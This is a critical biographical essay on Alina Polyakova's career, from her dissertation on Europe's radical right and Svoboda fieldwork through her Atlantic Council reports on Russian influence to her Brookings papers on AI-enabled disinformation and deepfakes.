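# Alina Polyakova's career, from a Berkeley doctorate in sociology to president of CEPA

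## Education and doctoral research on Europe's radical right

Alina Polyakova is a sociologist of European and Russian politics who became president and chief executive of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, in 2020. She left Soviet Kyiv for the United States in 1991, completed a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013, and then held a research post at the University of Bern. In the mid-2010s she joined the Atlantic Council and began to focus on Russian influence in Europe, including Russia's ties to far-right parties. She later moved to the Brookings Institution, where she turned to technology. Her earlier academic work was on the radical right, meaning parties and movements that define the nation by ethnicity and want to exclude those outside it.

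Polyakova's family settled in Atlanta, where she studied at Emory University. In *Meet Alina Polyakova, David Rubenstein Fellow*, a Brookings interview from her time there, she recalls economics as "an unsatisfying answer as to how the world actually worked". She says sociology began to fill the gaps that economics left about society, culture and power. The switch was probably less sharp than this suggests, since her Emory degree was in both economics and sociology, according to a biography from the conference organiser Concordia. After a Fulbright year in Germany, she went to Berkeley for graduate work in sociology. Neil Fligstein, who studies markets and European integration, chaired her dissertation committee.

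### The thesis and its debt to Polanyi

Polyakova (2013) argued in *The Dark Side of European Integration* that the European Union had united its members' economies but not their peoples, and that the economic project was itself driving people back towards the nation. The EU's founders had expected shared markets, and eventually a shared currency, to produce solidarity.

The argument draws on Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944), which described a "double movement" in nineteenth-century Europe. Political and economic elites try to set up a market that regulates itself. Such a market has to treat labour, land and money as goods, although nobody produces them for sale, and if governments leave it alone, it exhausts the people and places it depends on. Society then tries to bring the market back under social control. This reaction can come from the left, as with the New Deal in the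 United States, or from the right, as with fascism between the wars.

In Polyakova's version, the single market and the euro are the first half of the movement. A government without its own currency cannot set interest rates, and during the debt crisis that followed the 2008 crash, the EU also pressed several governments to cut pensions and unemployment pay. She reasoned that if states can no longer shield people from the market, the protective reaction has to come from elsewhere in society, and that nationalism could be one such reaction.

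Explaining the radical right as a Polanyian countermovement has problems, some of which Polyakova raises herself. Radical-right parties favoured free markets in the 1980s, which fits poorly with the idea of a revolt against them, and moved towards generous welfare for the ethnic majority alone only in the 1990s. Polanyi also gave no test for distinguishing a countermovement from other protests. He thought the reaction arose spontaneously, whereas Polyakova saw organisers deliberately putting economic grievances into national terms.

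Her conclusion is more cautious than her abstract. She writes in the abstract that integration "is leading to cultural disintegration", but in the final chapter she leaves open whether the various signs of nationalism add up to a Polanyian countermovement. She also explains that she did not conceive the project as a book and that each chapter stands alone, so the strength of the general thesis depends on what three quite different studies can jointly support.

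### National identity and the financial crisis

Polyakova wrote the first study with Fligstein. It uses the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, which asked people in 2005 and 2010 whether they saw themselves as belonging to their nation only, to Europe only, or to both, and if both, which came first. Across the EU, the nation-only group grew from 41 to 46 percent, while the group that put nation before Europe shrank from 48 to 41 percent. The other groups hardly changed in size. This suggests that people with a weak attachment to Europe had dropped it, but the survey questioned different people each time, so it cannot show whether any individual changed their mind.

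Fligstein and Polyakova treated the financial crisis as a natural experiment, reasoning that if economic shocks push people back toward national identities, the effect should be largest where the shock was worst. They calculated that each 1 percent fall in GDP per person between 2007 and 2009 was associated with a 0.8 percent rise in the probability that someone identified only with their nation. Growth in public debt also raised that probability, but by less. Rising unemployment had no significant effect.

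The design is weaker than the phrase "natural experiment" implies. The model with the crisis variables uses only the 2010 survey, so it compares countries after the crash without accounting for how common nation-only identity was in each one beforehand. Latvia, Estonia, Ireland and Lithuania had the deepest slumps, and all four were already above the EU average for nation-only identity in 2005. Some of the apparent effect of the crisis may therefore reflect differences that existed before it.

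The chapter's figures on changes in identity fit the argument less well. Nation-only identity rose most in the Czech Republic (21 points), Slovenia (20) and Romania (17), though Romania's GDP per person had barely changed. Estonia's GDP per person had fallen by 17 percent, but its nation-only share fell by a point. The share also fell in Spain, where unemployment rose by almost ten points.

The study also found that people who placed themselves on the political right were no more likely than others to identify only with the nation, and that having a radical-right party in parliament made no detectable difference either. So even if the crisis made Europeans more national in outlook, it does not follow that it made them more willing to vote for the radical right.

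### Votes for the radical right, 1990 to 2012

For the second study, Polyakova collected the results of 167 parliamentary elections in 27 countries, sixteen in Western Europe and eleven in the formerly communist East, and calculated the radical-right parties' combined share of the vote in each election. These parties had done worse in the East than in the West, although many scholars had expected the East's poorer economies, young democracies and weak civic life to help them. Polyakova later wrote a journal article about this puzzle, *The Backward East?* (2015).

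Most earlier studies had left out elections in which no radical-right party won votes, so they studied only the successes. Polyakova included these elections, along with Ireland and Spain, where she counted no radical-right party. Because a vote share cannot fall below zero, she used a tobit model, a form of regression for data with a lower limit. Each coefficient gives the change in support associated with a one-unit change in one factor while the others stay fixed.

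She began with economics and immigration, then added political factors, social factors, and finally interactions, which allow a factor's effect to differ between the East and the West. The main coefficients are below, with an asterisk marking those statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| | Economics and immigration | Political factors added | Social factors added | Interactions added |
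|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | −14.4* | −15.1* | −17.8* | 25.8 |
| Immigrants, % of population | 1.06* | 0.91* | 0.74* | 0.39 |
| Political stability | | −5.54* | −5.86* | 0.65 |
| Trust in other people, % | | | −0.14 | 0.53* |
| Extra effect of stability in the East | | | | −10.2* |
| Extra effect of trust in the East | | | | −1.07* |
| Elections in the model | 165 | 129 | 123 | 123 |

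Neither GDP per person nor unemployment was significant in any of the four models, and Polyakova got the same result when she used changes in both instead of levels. She therefore rejected the common view that economic decline strengthens the radical right. Immigration lost its significance in the last step, so she concluded that it could not explain the difference between East and West. She attributed that difference to political stability and trust.

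The model measures stability with a World Bank index of how likely observers think it is that violence or unconstitutional means will destabilise or overthrow a government. The index runs from −2.5 to 2.5. For a one-point rise in stability, the model predicts a change in radical-right support of 0.65 points in a Western country, which is indistinguishable from zero, and a fall of about 9.6 points in an Eastern one (0.65 minus 10.2). The 10.2 points are the difference between the two regions' predicted changes. A one-point rise is very large, because the whole sample spans only about 2.2 points. For a half-point rise, the difference is about five points.

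Polyakova writes that stability lowers radical-right support everywhere, and more strongly in the East. But when her model allows the effect to differ by region, stability has no detectable effect in the West, and a separate Western model gives the same result. The mismatch between her text and her results is greater for trust. She writes that Western Europeans support the radical right regardless of how much they trust each other, but the Western coefficient is positive and significant, meaning that more trust went with more support. She does not explain this finding, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which trust protects democracies.

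The 14.4-point gap between East and West in the first model is hard to take at face value. Polyakova reads it as the amount by which support is lower in an Eastern country. But the models also include an indicator for each country, to account for its constant characteristics, and once every Eastern country has its own indicator, another for "the East" adds no information. Statistical software can estimate it only by dropping one of the others. The coefficient then probably compares a single Eastern country with Austria, the reference case, whose Freedom Party is among the most successful in Europe. The average results also suggest that 14.4 points is too large for a general East-West gap. Radical-right parties won 6.9 percent across all the elections, so even if the Eastern parties had won nothing, the Western average would have been only about 11.8 percent. This comparison is rough, since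 a tobit coefficient refers to an underlying level of support that can go below zero. In the last model the coefficient changes to plus 25.8 and is no longer significant, but there it describes a hypothetical Eastern country in which nobody trusts anyone.

The number of elections falls from 165 to 123 as the models add variables. Polyakova's figure of 106 for the later models counts only the elections in which the radical right won any votes. The number falls mainly because the stability index starts in 1996, so the models that support the finding about instability in the East miss the early 1990s, when the East was least stable. Trust comes from three survey waves, around 1990, 2000 and 2008, with straight lines drawn between them, so much of the variation in that variable comes from interpolation.

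With so few cases, a coefficient can lose its significance without being zero. The plausible range for the immigration coefficient in the last model is roughly −0.4 to 1.1, which still includes the first model's estimate of 1.06. Polyakova's later statement that immigration rates "have no effect" on these parties in Western Europe is stronger than these results support.

Polyakova's results for electoral systems are unusable, as she partly concedes. Proportional representation appears to hurt the radical right, contrary to expectation. But her small majoritarian group consists largely of Austria, France and Britain, and Austria elects its parliament by proportional representation.

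The most serious gap is that none of the election models includes a measure of European integration, such as years of EU membership, use of the euro or the transfer of powers to Brussels, although Polyakova's thesis is that integration is the cause. The sample includes Switzerland and Norway, which never joined the EU but have strong radical-right parties; the Swiss People's Party is the largest in its country. The models test only rival explanations. Ruling out economic decline, even if she had done so conclusively, would not show that integration is the cause, and it is hard to reconcile with a theory that begins from the damage markets do.

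### Fieldwork among Svoboda's activists

For the third study, Polyakova spent ten months in Ukraine over three trips between 2009 and 2012, interviewing activists of Svoboda (Freedom), a radical-right party. Svoboda had started in the western city of L'viv as the Social-National Party of Ukraine. In 2004 it changed its name and dropped an emblem modelled on a Nazi SS symbol, but kept its programme, which included recording ethnicity in passports. It won 0.76 percent of the national vote in 2007, and hardly anyone in Kyiv took it seriously when Polyakova began her interviews. In 2012 it won 10.44 percent and 37 of the 450 seats in parliament.

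She compared two neighbouring western regions, Galicia and Volyn. About 96 percent of people in each identified as ethnically Ukrainian, so ethnicity and language could not account for differences between them. But Galicia, centred on L'viv, had a long nationalist tradition and an active civic life, while Volyn had much less of either. Her third site was Kyiv, where the party had its headquarters.

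Most of the activists had joined through friends, and many described themselves as not "politically minded" at the time. One 21-year-old student in L'viv had wandered over to Svoboda's tent on the main square after a beer, gone along to an anti-communist rally and become interested after he was beaten up there. His girlfriend had been reading to children in orphanages when Svoboda activists began to help with the fundraising. The party ran film clubs, concerts and "Ukrainian discos", often without putting its name on them. Polyakova attended an evening lecture on the origins of Ukrainian names, introduced by a party deputy, and afterwards asked a group of students why they had come. The party member who had organised the evening said "Not yet!" when one student answered that she was no nationalist and was only there to see her friends.

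Such accounts led Polyakova to the finding in her dissertation that has probably held up best. Svoboda's activists often got involved through friends, then went to events, then built a social life inside the movement, and only then formed a settled ideology. Theories of social movements usually assume that people hold a belief first and then look for a group that shares it. The sociologist Ziad Munson had reported the same sequence as Polyakova among American anti-abortion activists in 2008, and she extended his finding to a radical-right party.

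The pattern was weaker in Volyn. The region had fewer student groups and less political life, so party organisers searched for recruits on vkontakte, a Russian-language social network. The people they found tended to have clearer views already. One young woman, who had resented being taught in Russian as a child, read about a Svoboda protest over school textbooks and went to the party's tent to fill in a form. In L'viv, party leaders called the smaller nationalist groups Svoboda's youth wing, but a member of one such group in Luts'k, in Volyn, dismissed the party as "a bunch of fascists". Beliefs therefore seem to follow membership mainly where a movement is already part of ordinary social life.

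In the election study, trust went with lower support for the radical right in the East, in line with the classical view that civic life protects democracy. Yet Svoboda did best where civic life was liveliest, taking 34 percent in Galicia in 2012 against 17 percent in Volyn. This seems to fit better with the work of Dylan Riley, another member of Polyakova's committee, who had found that interwar fascism took root in regions with dense networks of associations. Svoboda recruited through clubs and friendships, so it needed places that had them. In a separate theoretical chapter, Polyakova added that parties and protest movements tend to blur together where the state is open to challengers and political positions are not yet fixed, which fairly describes how Svoboda operated.

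Descriptions of the study have overstated its size. Polyakova conducted 111 interviews: 70 with party members, 23 with members of other nationalist groups, and 18 with academics, journalists and other experts. At most 93 were with activists, and 55 of those were informal conversations, typically at rallies and sometimes only fifteen minutes long. In her abstract, however, she describes "over 100 in-depth interviews" with members of Svoboda, and Wilson Center's *Alina Polyakova*, a profile from a later fellowship, says she interviewed over 100 radical-right activists. The interview with Brookings gives the duration as about two years rather than ten months.

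Ninety-three is still a large sample for a group this hard to reach. The party kept its membership list secret, so Polyakova relied on each contact to introduce her to others. She could not record anyone, so she reconstructed the quotations from notes. She had no comparison group of similar young people who did not join.

The activists' recollections may also be unreliable, because they were describing their earlier selves after months or years in the movement. Polyakova observed that they were keen to present themselves as normal Ukrainians whom the media had slandered, so they might have said "I only came along with my friends" whether or not it was true. Her conversations with newcomers at events, who had not yet joined anything, are better evidence on this point.

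Ukraine is also an odd place to look for a backlash against European integration. It was outside the EU, and the activists Polyakova quotes hardly mention the EU. They talk about the Russian language, Soviet textbooks and the wartime nationalist army.

### Bern, the Wilson Center and the 2015 book

After her doctorate, Polyakova became a researcher at the University of Bern, where she began a manuscript on post-Soviet identities and the Ukraine crisis. She also held a short fellowship at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, under Title VIII, a State Department programme that had already helped fund her dissertation. Her project there examined Svoboda after the Euromaidan, the mass protests in Kyiv that brought down President Viktor Yanukovych in early 2014. The Wilson Center's summary of the project asks why the far right ended up on the political margins after being a visible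 part of a successful uprising, when it might have expected to gain votes. Polyakova planned to compare how the movement organised before and after the protests, but the summary includes no findings.

The German publisher ibidem released the dissertation as a book in 2015, under the same main title, in its series *Explorations of the Far Right*. Shekhovtsov (2015), the series editor, announced it in *A new book published in the "Explorations of the Far Right" book series*. The announcement states, with none of the hesitation of Polyakova's final chapter, that the European economic project "has produced a cultural backlash" and that radical-right ideologies are the result. It also includes warm praise from the political scientist Andreas Umland for a study that reached beyond the EU's borders and included fieldwork in western Ukraine. Umland was hardly neutral, since the book's front matter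 lists him on the series' editorial committee and Polyakova thanks him there for suggesting the book to the series.

A larger change appears in the table of contents, which includes the election study, the Svoboda fieldwork and the theoretical chapter but not the Eurobarometer study with Fligstein. Polyakova and Fligstein had already published on the subject with Wayne Sandholtz in 2012, and a co-written chapter may not have belonged in a book by one author. Still, the Eurobarometer study was the only one of the three studies that measured anything about the EU, such as how long a country had been a member or whether it used the euro. Without it, the empirical work in *The Dark Side of European Integration* consists of election models that omit integration and a case study from a country outside the EU.

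Schmidt's *Book Review*, in the *Journal for Deradicalization*, describes how the book moves from many countries to one and then to pure theory, with a different method each time. Schmidt also calls the idea that social integration has not followed economic integration an "assumption" of the book. The dissertation's Eurobarometer chapter had set out to test that claim.

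## The Atlantic Council and Russian influence in Europe

Polyakova moved to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that works on relations between North America and Europe, probably in early 2015. The Moscow Times (2014) still described her as a senior research fellow at Bern on 25 November 2014. By May 2015 she was associate director of the Council's Dinu Patriciu Eurasia Center. She was its deputy director by January 2016, when the Institute of Modern Russia published a paper of hers, and later became the Council's director of research for Europe and Eurasia. Her November 2016 biography still lists a Swiss research fellowship, so her academic and policy jobs may have overlapped.

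### From the far right to Moscow

Polyakova's work on Russian influence grew out of her research on the far right. Svoboda's activists had defined themselves against Russia, but by 2014 several far-right parties inside the EU were praising Vladimir Putin. When Russia annexed Crimea that March, Marine Le Pen, leader of France's National Front, and politicians from Austria's Freedom Party and other far-right groups endorsed the referendum Russia had staged there.

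In *Strange Bedfellows*, a September 2014 article, Polyakova wrote that the relationship between Russia and Europe's far-right parties might be a marriage of convenience but also showed "signs of genuine affection". Vladimir Putin gained leverage against NATO, and the parties gained an example of a leader who defied Brussels and Washington in the name of sovereignty and traditional values. She was unsure that the relationship would last. She also thought it easy to overstate the far right's gains in that year's European elections, because turnout was low, the European Parliament was weak and the parties had split into rival alliances. She saw an indirect danger that centrist politicians who feared losing voters to these parties might soften their line on Russia.

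A year later, in *Putinism and the European Far Right* (2015), she restated the argument using the term "frame", which social movement researchers use for a shared account of what is wrong and who is to blame. Polyakova argued that the parties' hostility to the EU fitted into Putin's anti-Western frame, and that social conservatism supported both. She also suggested that ideology might matter more than money in what the parties got from the relationship, which is an important concession because people who already agree with Moscow don't need its instructions.

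The paper contains careless numerical errors. According to its main text, the National Front received 40 million euros from a Russian-controlled bank, but according to its appendix, the party received nine million as part of a 40-million loan. A table of national election results gives the National Front 0.35 percent of the vote in 2012 and the UK Independence Party (UKIP) 0.2 percent in 2015. They actually won about 14 and 12.6 percent. The table's figures match the parties' shares of seats (two of 577 and one of 650), so Polyakova seems to have confused seats with votes.

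In February 2016, *Foreign Policy* published two opposing articles within ten days. In *Europe's Extremists Are Not Putin's Fault*, Radnitz (2016) told Europeans to look to Brussels for the source of their extremism. Polyakova's article, *Why Europe is right to fear Putin's useful idiots*, presented Russian support for right-wing parties as an attempt to subvert the European idea. Radnitz's position was close to the one in Polyakova's own dissertation, where she had blamed European integration for the radical right. Both explanations can be true if the EU's failings produced the parties and Russia then helped them, but the question is then how much difference Russia's help made.

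### Tracing Russian soldiers in Ukraine

Before taking up that question at length, Polyakova helped investigate whether Russia had troops in Ukraine. Putin denied it on television in April 2015. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Czuperski, Herbst and colleagues (2015) set out to prove him wrong through open-source investigation, which establishes facts from public material such as satellite images, videos and social media posts. Polyakova was one of five authors and visited the conflict zone that spring. Another was Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, which had experience with these methods.

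The main technique was geolocation. Most pictures online don't include the coordinates where they were taken, but an investigator can find the place by matching landmarks in the picture to satellite and street-level images.

One of the soldiers Czuperski and colleagues traced was Bato Dambayev, of the 37th Motorized Infantry Brigade from Buryatia in Siberia. On his VKontakte page they found a picture of him with a husky puppy. They placed the picture at a military camp near Kuzminka, 46 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. The camp had not existed before 2014. Other soldiers from his brigade and from the 5th Tank Brigade had posed with the puppies that lived there that winter. Another picture showed Dambayev in the nearby Russian city of Taganrog.

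On 23 February 2015 Dambayev posted a new profile picture, taken near a checkpoint. The investigators matched the scene to the eastern edge of Vuhlehirsk, a Ukrainian town near Debaltseve, and worked out that the camera had faced north-west. Debaltseve, a railway hub, had fallen to Russian-led forces five days earlier, despite a ceasefire. Dambayev soon deleted the picture, but other users had saved copies.

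The investigators used an interview in the Russian newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* to connect Dambayev to a wider deployment. Dorzhi Batomunkuyev, a soldier of the 5th Tank Brigade, had said that contract soldiers from Kyakhta, where Dambayev's brigade was based, crossed the border with him to fight at Debaltseve. Journalists there had also noticed many soldiers who called themselves Buryats. This evidence is essential because the photographs put Dambayev at the camp and then in Ukraine but cannot show whether he went under orders or as a volunteer, and Putin openly admitted that Russian volunteers were fighting there.

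Vehicles were easier to track. Someone filmed a self-propelled howitzer in Rostov-on-Don, Russia, in July 2014, and an Al Jazeera crew filmed what appears to be the same one in Ukraine that September, with the same white blotch on its turret and the same hand-painted railway marking.

The artillery analysis required more inference. The shape of a shell crater indicates the direction the shell came from. Near the Ukrainian town of Amvrosiivka, the team measured 330 craters and calculated an average direction of 193.97 degrees, slightly west of due south. Searching along that line, they found burn marks from rocket launchers 14.6 kilometres away, about 750 metres inside Russia. The method isn't precise to two decimal places, because the team assumed a straight flight path and ignored wind. But the coordinates they published give a true bearing of about 193 degrees, so the estimate was off by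 less than one degree, or roughly 230 metres at that distance.

The direction of the craters alone would not have shown where the fire came from, since most of the line along that direction runs through Ukraine. Burn marks showed the firing position on that line, and their orientation matched that of the craters.

All this is strong evidence that Russian soldiers and weapons were in Ukraine and that Russian artillery fired across the border. The claim that the Kremlin "manufactured" the war depends on other evidence, chiefly that Russians such as Igor Girkin, a security service colonel, led the separatists at the start. The project also had backers with a stake in its findings. The Ukrainian World Congress helped fund the Council's work on Ukraine, and its president endorsed the findings in the preface. But readers could check many of the steps because the report included coordinates and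 links. The European Court of Human Rights later accepted the larger point, ruling in January 2023 that Russia had controlled the separatist areas since 11 May 2014.

### *The Kremlin's Trojan Horses*

In *The Kremlin's Trojan Horses* (2016), Polyakova, Laruelle and colleagues studied Russia's allies in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. In her introduction, Polyakova argued that Putin had revived "active measures", the Soviet term for covert political work abroad through media, front groups and sympathisers. Neil Barnett, who wrote the British chapter, used the term more broadly to include aggressive military posturing. The more general term "influence operation" means an organised, often covert, effort by a state to steer another country's politics or opinion.

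Polyakova argued that in former Soviet countries Russia wanted to control the government, or at least make a pro-Western one fail, while in the rest of Europe it wanted to weaken NATO and the EU. Western Europe lacked the large Russian-speaking minorities that Moscow could use elsewhere, so Moscow cultivated friendly politicians and set up pro-Russian civic organisations there. These were useful because they seemed independent. A French politician who calls for an end to sanctions is more persuasive than a Russian diplomat, but only as long as voters do not think Moscow is paying the politician.

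The clearest financial link was in France. The National Front borrowed nine million euros from the Moscow-based First Czech Russian Bank in 2014, and Le Pen asked Russia for another 27 million in 2016 after French banks had turned her down. Marlene Laruelle, a scholar of Russian nationalism who wrote the French chapter, noted that some analysts saw the money as a reward for supporting the annexation of Crimea. The timing fits that reading, but the loan cannot have created Le Pen's admiration for Putin, which came before it. The policy recommendations describe the lender as "a bank owned by a foreign power" but give no evidence of who owned it.

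Laruelle also described a network of institutions, including a Paris think tank run by a former member of the Russian parliament. In Germany, Stefan Meister of the German Council on Foreign Relations focused on business and the Social Democrats. Former chancellor Gerhard Schröder had become chairman of the Nord Stream gas pipeline company shortly after leaving office, and the German-Russian Forum, which brought politicians and executives together, got more than half its funding from German and Russian businesses. Barnett considered Britain less vulnerable than most of Europe, though he thought its party funding rules were weak.

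Polyakova and colleagues recommended that governments tighten the rules on foreign donations, penalise banks that launder money and set up task forces to examine links between the Kremlin and domestic parties. They wanted parties and civic groups to disclose their funding, and wanted the EU to pay for watchdog organisations. They also warned against restricting free expression in response.

The first sequel, *The Kremlin's Trojan Horses 2.0* (Polyakova, Kounalakis and colleagues, 2017), covered Greece, Italy and Spain, although Polyakova conceded that Spain had not yet been a target. She credited the original volume with prompting a British inquiry into the funding of the Brexit campaign, but the news story she cited was about the businessman Arron Banks, whom Barnett's chapter does not mention. The second sequel, *The Kremlin's Trojan Horses 3.0* (Polyakova, Splidsboel Hansen and colleagues,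 2018), covered Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. By then Polyakova was describing most of Russia's allies as home-grown.

### How much the influence achieves

Polyakova called the networks "hidden and non-transparent by design". This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a missing money trail could mean either that there was no money or that someone hid it well. Barnett's chapter, for example, discusses a short-lived company with links to a Conservative MP. He admits that nobody knows what the company did or how much money it handled, but he infers, mainly from when it closed, that its role may have been to channel unregulated funds into an election campaign.

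In November 2025 a London court sentenced Nathan Gill, a former UKIP member of the European Parliament (MEP), to ten and a half years in prison for taking bribes to make pro-Russian statements in 2018 and 2019. Barnett had pointed to the pro-Russian votes of UKIP's MEPs, but without evidence that anyone had paid them. The Gill case supports Polyakova's account of why Moscow would value voices that seem independent, but little can be inferred from it about the many politicians who took similar positions and against whom no such evidence exists.

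The 2016 map of "pro-Kremlin" parties blurs this difference. It includes the National Front, which had a Russian loan, alongside Britain's Labour Party and Italy's Democratic Party. An asterisk marks parties in which only individuals were pro-Russian, but Barnett's own table lists Labour as supporting both NATO and sanctions on Russia. The 2018 map includes the Danish People's Party, although Flemming Splidsboel Hansen, who wrote the Danish chapter, knew of no Trojan horses in Denmark and described the party's best-known defender of Russia as an anomaly in Danish politics. According to a note on that map, an earlier version also included two Swedish parties, which were removed at the author's request.

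Polyakova wrote in 2018 that people who advanced the Kremlin's agenda acted as "agents of influence" whether their motive was belief, profit or ignorance. By that definition, someone can be an agent without ever having dealt with Russia. Kreko had drawn finer distinctions in *Putin's far right and far left friends in Europe*, which sorted far-right parties after the 2014 European elections into committed, open and hostile, according to their stance on Russia. It classed the Finns Party as hostile, the Danish People's Party as open and the National Front as committed.

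Part of her case for a central strategy also looks weaker now. She cited a 2013 article by General Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's general staff, as describing a new Russian approach that relied on "indirect and asymmetric methods". The analyst Mark Galeotti, who had coined the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine", publicly apologised for it in 2018 and explained that Gerasimov had been describing what he thought the West was doing. Polyakova's own footnote leads to an article by Charles Bartles, *Getting Gerasimov Right*, which had made much the same correction. The loan and the party contacts are real, but they may reflect opportunism more than a master plan.

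The argument is weakest on whether Russia's efforts succeeded. In the Atlantic Council's *The Russian Plot against Europe*, an article adapted from the 2016 volume, Polyakova wrote that the effort to build networks "is working". As evidence she listed gains for anti-EU parties, the Brexit vote, the refugee crisis and the governments of Poland and Hungary. None of the volume's country chapters measures how much Russia contributed to any of these, and Poland's government was among Moscow's harshest critics. Polyakova also wrote that domestic discontent drove the parties and that Russian support only intensified it. Laruelle went further and found that attitudes to Russia did not determine how the French voted.

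Makarychev and Braghiroli (2016) described Russian propagandists as trying to attach their country to a European trend of hostility to the EU and migration, which again suggests that the trend came first. An opinion article in The Moscow Times, *Putin's Useful Idiots Are the Ones Calling People Useful Idiots* (2019), also objected that casting Putin as a master puppeteer exaggerates his power and so helps those who would rather give him some of what he wants.

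EU sanctions are probably the fairest test, because Polyakova listed votes against them among the things Moscow wanted from its allies. Every member state had to approve the sanctions, so one friendly government could have ended them. Greece's prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, openly opposed them and visited Putin in 2015 while his country was close to bankruptcy, but he came home without money and never used his veto. The EU greatly expanded the sanctions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

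## Brookings and the turn to AI and digital authoritarianism

Polyakova left the Atlantic Council in 2017 for the Brookings Institution, one of Washington's oldest think tanks, where she was one of the first ten David M. Rubenstein Fellows. Brookings had announced the two-year fellowships for early- and mid-career researchers that March, with a gift from Rubenstein, a private-equity investor who co-chaired its board. It also hoped the fellowships would make its staff more diverse. Polyakova's entry in Brookings' *2017 Rubenstein Fellows* mentions European politics, far-right populism and Russian foreign policy, but not technology.

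By June 2019, Polyakova was director of Brookings' Global Democracy and Emerging Technology project. She probably took up the post that spring. Her written testimony for a Senate hearing scheduled for 26 March, *Five Years after the Revolution of Dignity*, lists her as a Rubenstein Fellow. The hearing moved to June, and the version dated 18 June lists her as the project's director. A speaker biography in *Russian Political Warfare*, an event page from CISAC, a Stanford security centre, describes her as its founding director. According to DISARM's database entry *Brookings Institution*, the project dealt with technological threats from states and other groups, and brought technologists and policymakers together. She stayed at Brookings until February 2020.

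In her interview with Brookings, Polyakova said she had never expected to work on technology. But the digital revolution, she said, was changing societies before anyone understood the consequences, and she wanted to know how states and others might use the new tools maliciously. She joked that she always looks at "the dark side of things", as in the title of her first book. She said she was interested in AI and the ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, but only AI became important in her main Brookings papers.

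### Political warfare and the AI forecasts

Political warfare is the use of means short of open war, such as disinformation and political alliances, to weaken an opponent. *The Future of Political Warfare* (Polyakova and Boyer, 2018) does not formally define the term, but it describes Russia's version as a mixture of disinformation, cyberattacks and friendly political parties (the subject of the *Trojan Horses* reports). Polyakova's co-author, Spencer Boyer, had been the US intelligence community's senior analyst for Europe.

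The paper begins with two Ukrainian elections. In 2004, supporters of Moscow's candidate stuffed ballot boxes and sent masked men to polling stations, and the fraud was so obvious that protests forced a new vote. In 2014, hackers linked to Russia planted malware in the election commission's computers that would have shown the ultranationalist party Right Sector as the winner. Ukrainian experts found the malware less than an hour before the results were due. Russian state media still reported the fake result, but Right Sector had won less than 1 percent.

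Polyakova and Boyer thought the online methods of 2018 were still crude enough to detect. Bots became active at the same time, repeated themselves and posted faster than any human could. Within three to five years, they expected, AI would make fake accounts behave like people. Operators would use personal data to decide whom to target and how. Facebook reactions such as the angry or sad face already revealed what upset users. The content would be AI-generated audio and video. In their scenario, thousands of fake accounts spread a fabricated video of a politician insulting voters, adverts carry it to the people most likely to take offence, and new fakes appear before officials have debunked the first.

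Some of the evidence for the targeting step was weaker than they made it sound. They cite a Stanford study as showing that AI could predict sexual orientation from a photograph with 90 percent accuracy, but the software was choosing which of two people was gay. For men, it was right 81 percent of the time with one photograph of each person and 91 percent with five. They also write that the data firm Cambridge Analytica targeted British voters during the Brexit referendum, but Britain's data protection regulator later concluded that the firm had not been involved beyond some early enquiries.

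Polyakova's solo paper *Weapons of the weak*, which Brookings published in November 2018, explains why Russia in particular would want such tools. Russia produced less than 2 percent of world output and, by one estimate, spent about $12.5 million a year on AI research, while the Pentagon spent $7.4 billion on AI and related fields. Russia had little chance of leading in AI, but it had not needed to invent anything in 2016 either. The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that ran fake American accounts, had used the same Facebook tools as any advertiser. If technology companies kept improving their tools and selling them cheaply, Russia could benefit from research it could not afford. Debunking a fake would also take more resources than making one.

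Russia's opponents can use cheap tools too, so the argument also depends on democracies not responding with the same tactics. Polyakova and Boyer wanted them to hold back because they thought government counter-propaganda would destroy what trust citizens had left. In a footnote to *Weapons of the weak*, Polyakova corrected the reading of General Gerasimov's article that had supported her 2016 case for a central Russian strategy.

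She put the known cost of the 2016 operation at about $4 million. Of this, $3 million was for two years of the Internet Research Agency's American work. She calculated that figure by assigning a tenth of the agency's $1.25 million monthly budget to its American department, which had about a tenth of the staff. This probably overstates spending in the first year, when the department was smaller. The items with specific figures add up to only $3.15 million, and the rest is an allowance for producing content and hacking the Democrats. Still, even several times her total would be little money for a state.

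Her claim that this investment "produced high returns" is harder to defend. She cites the 125 million Americans the agency's posts reached on Facebook, but this figure counts everyone who may have had a post in their feed, whether or not they read it. In 2023, Gregory Eady and colleagues compared the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans with their survey answers during the 2016 campaign and reported no measurable link between exposure to the agency's accounts and changes in attitudes or voting. The Carnegie Endowment also warned in 2021 that Russian campaigns can be clumsy or fail, and that some of the damage comes from how Americans misread or mishandle them.

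*Weapons of the weak* contains three main forecasts. Polyakova expected disinformation to move from text and pictures to generated audio and video, which people can follow without being able to read. She thought chatbots that imitate emotion might befriend intelligence officers or politicians and get secrets out of them without hacking. She also expected advertising software to target personalised messages so precisely that a campaign could discourage voting in the most vulnerable districts. To show the power of video, she cited false clips on WhatsApp that had led to mob killings in India. The best-known clip was made without AI, by cutting a Pakistani child-safety film to look like a real kidnapping.

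In both papers Polyakova wanted Western governments to deter such attacks by announcing the consequences in advance. The evidence that this works is thin. She and Boyer suggested that German warnings probably helped persuade the Kremlin not to leak data stolen from the German parliament in 2015, but there could be many other reasons why it was not leaked. They also called for research on the "demand side" of disinformation, or why people find it appealing. This was close to a question Polyakova had once asked about Svoboda's recruits, but she did not pursue it in either paper.

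### What became of the forecasts

The three to five years ended between 2021 and 2023. In July 2019, Polyakova was still telling Congress in *US efforts to counter Russian disinformation and malign influence* that deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio of real people) could drive "the next great leap". The best-known case from the war in Ukraine came in March 2022, when hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian news site that showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling soldiers to surrender. The head did not match the body, and Zelensky soon replied with a real video. The prediction that people might be unable to tell real video from fake "in the very near term" was therefore premature.

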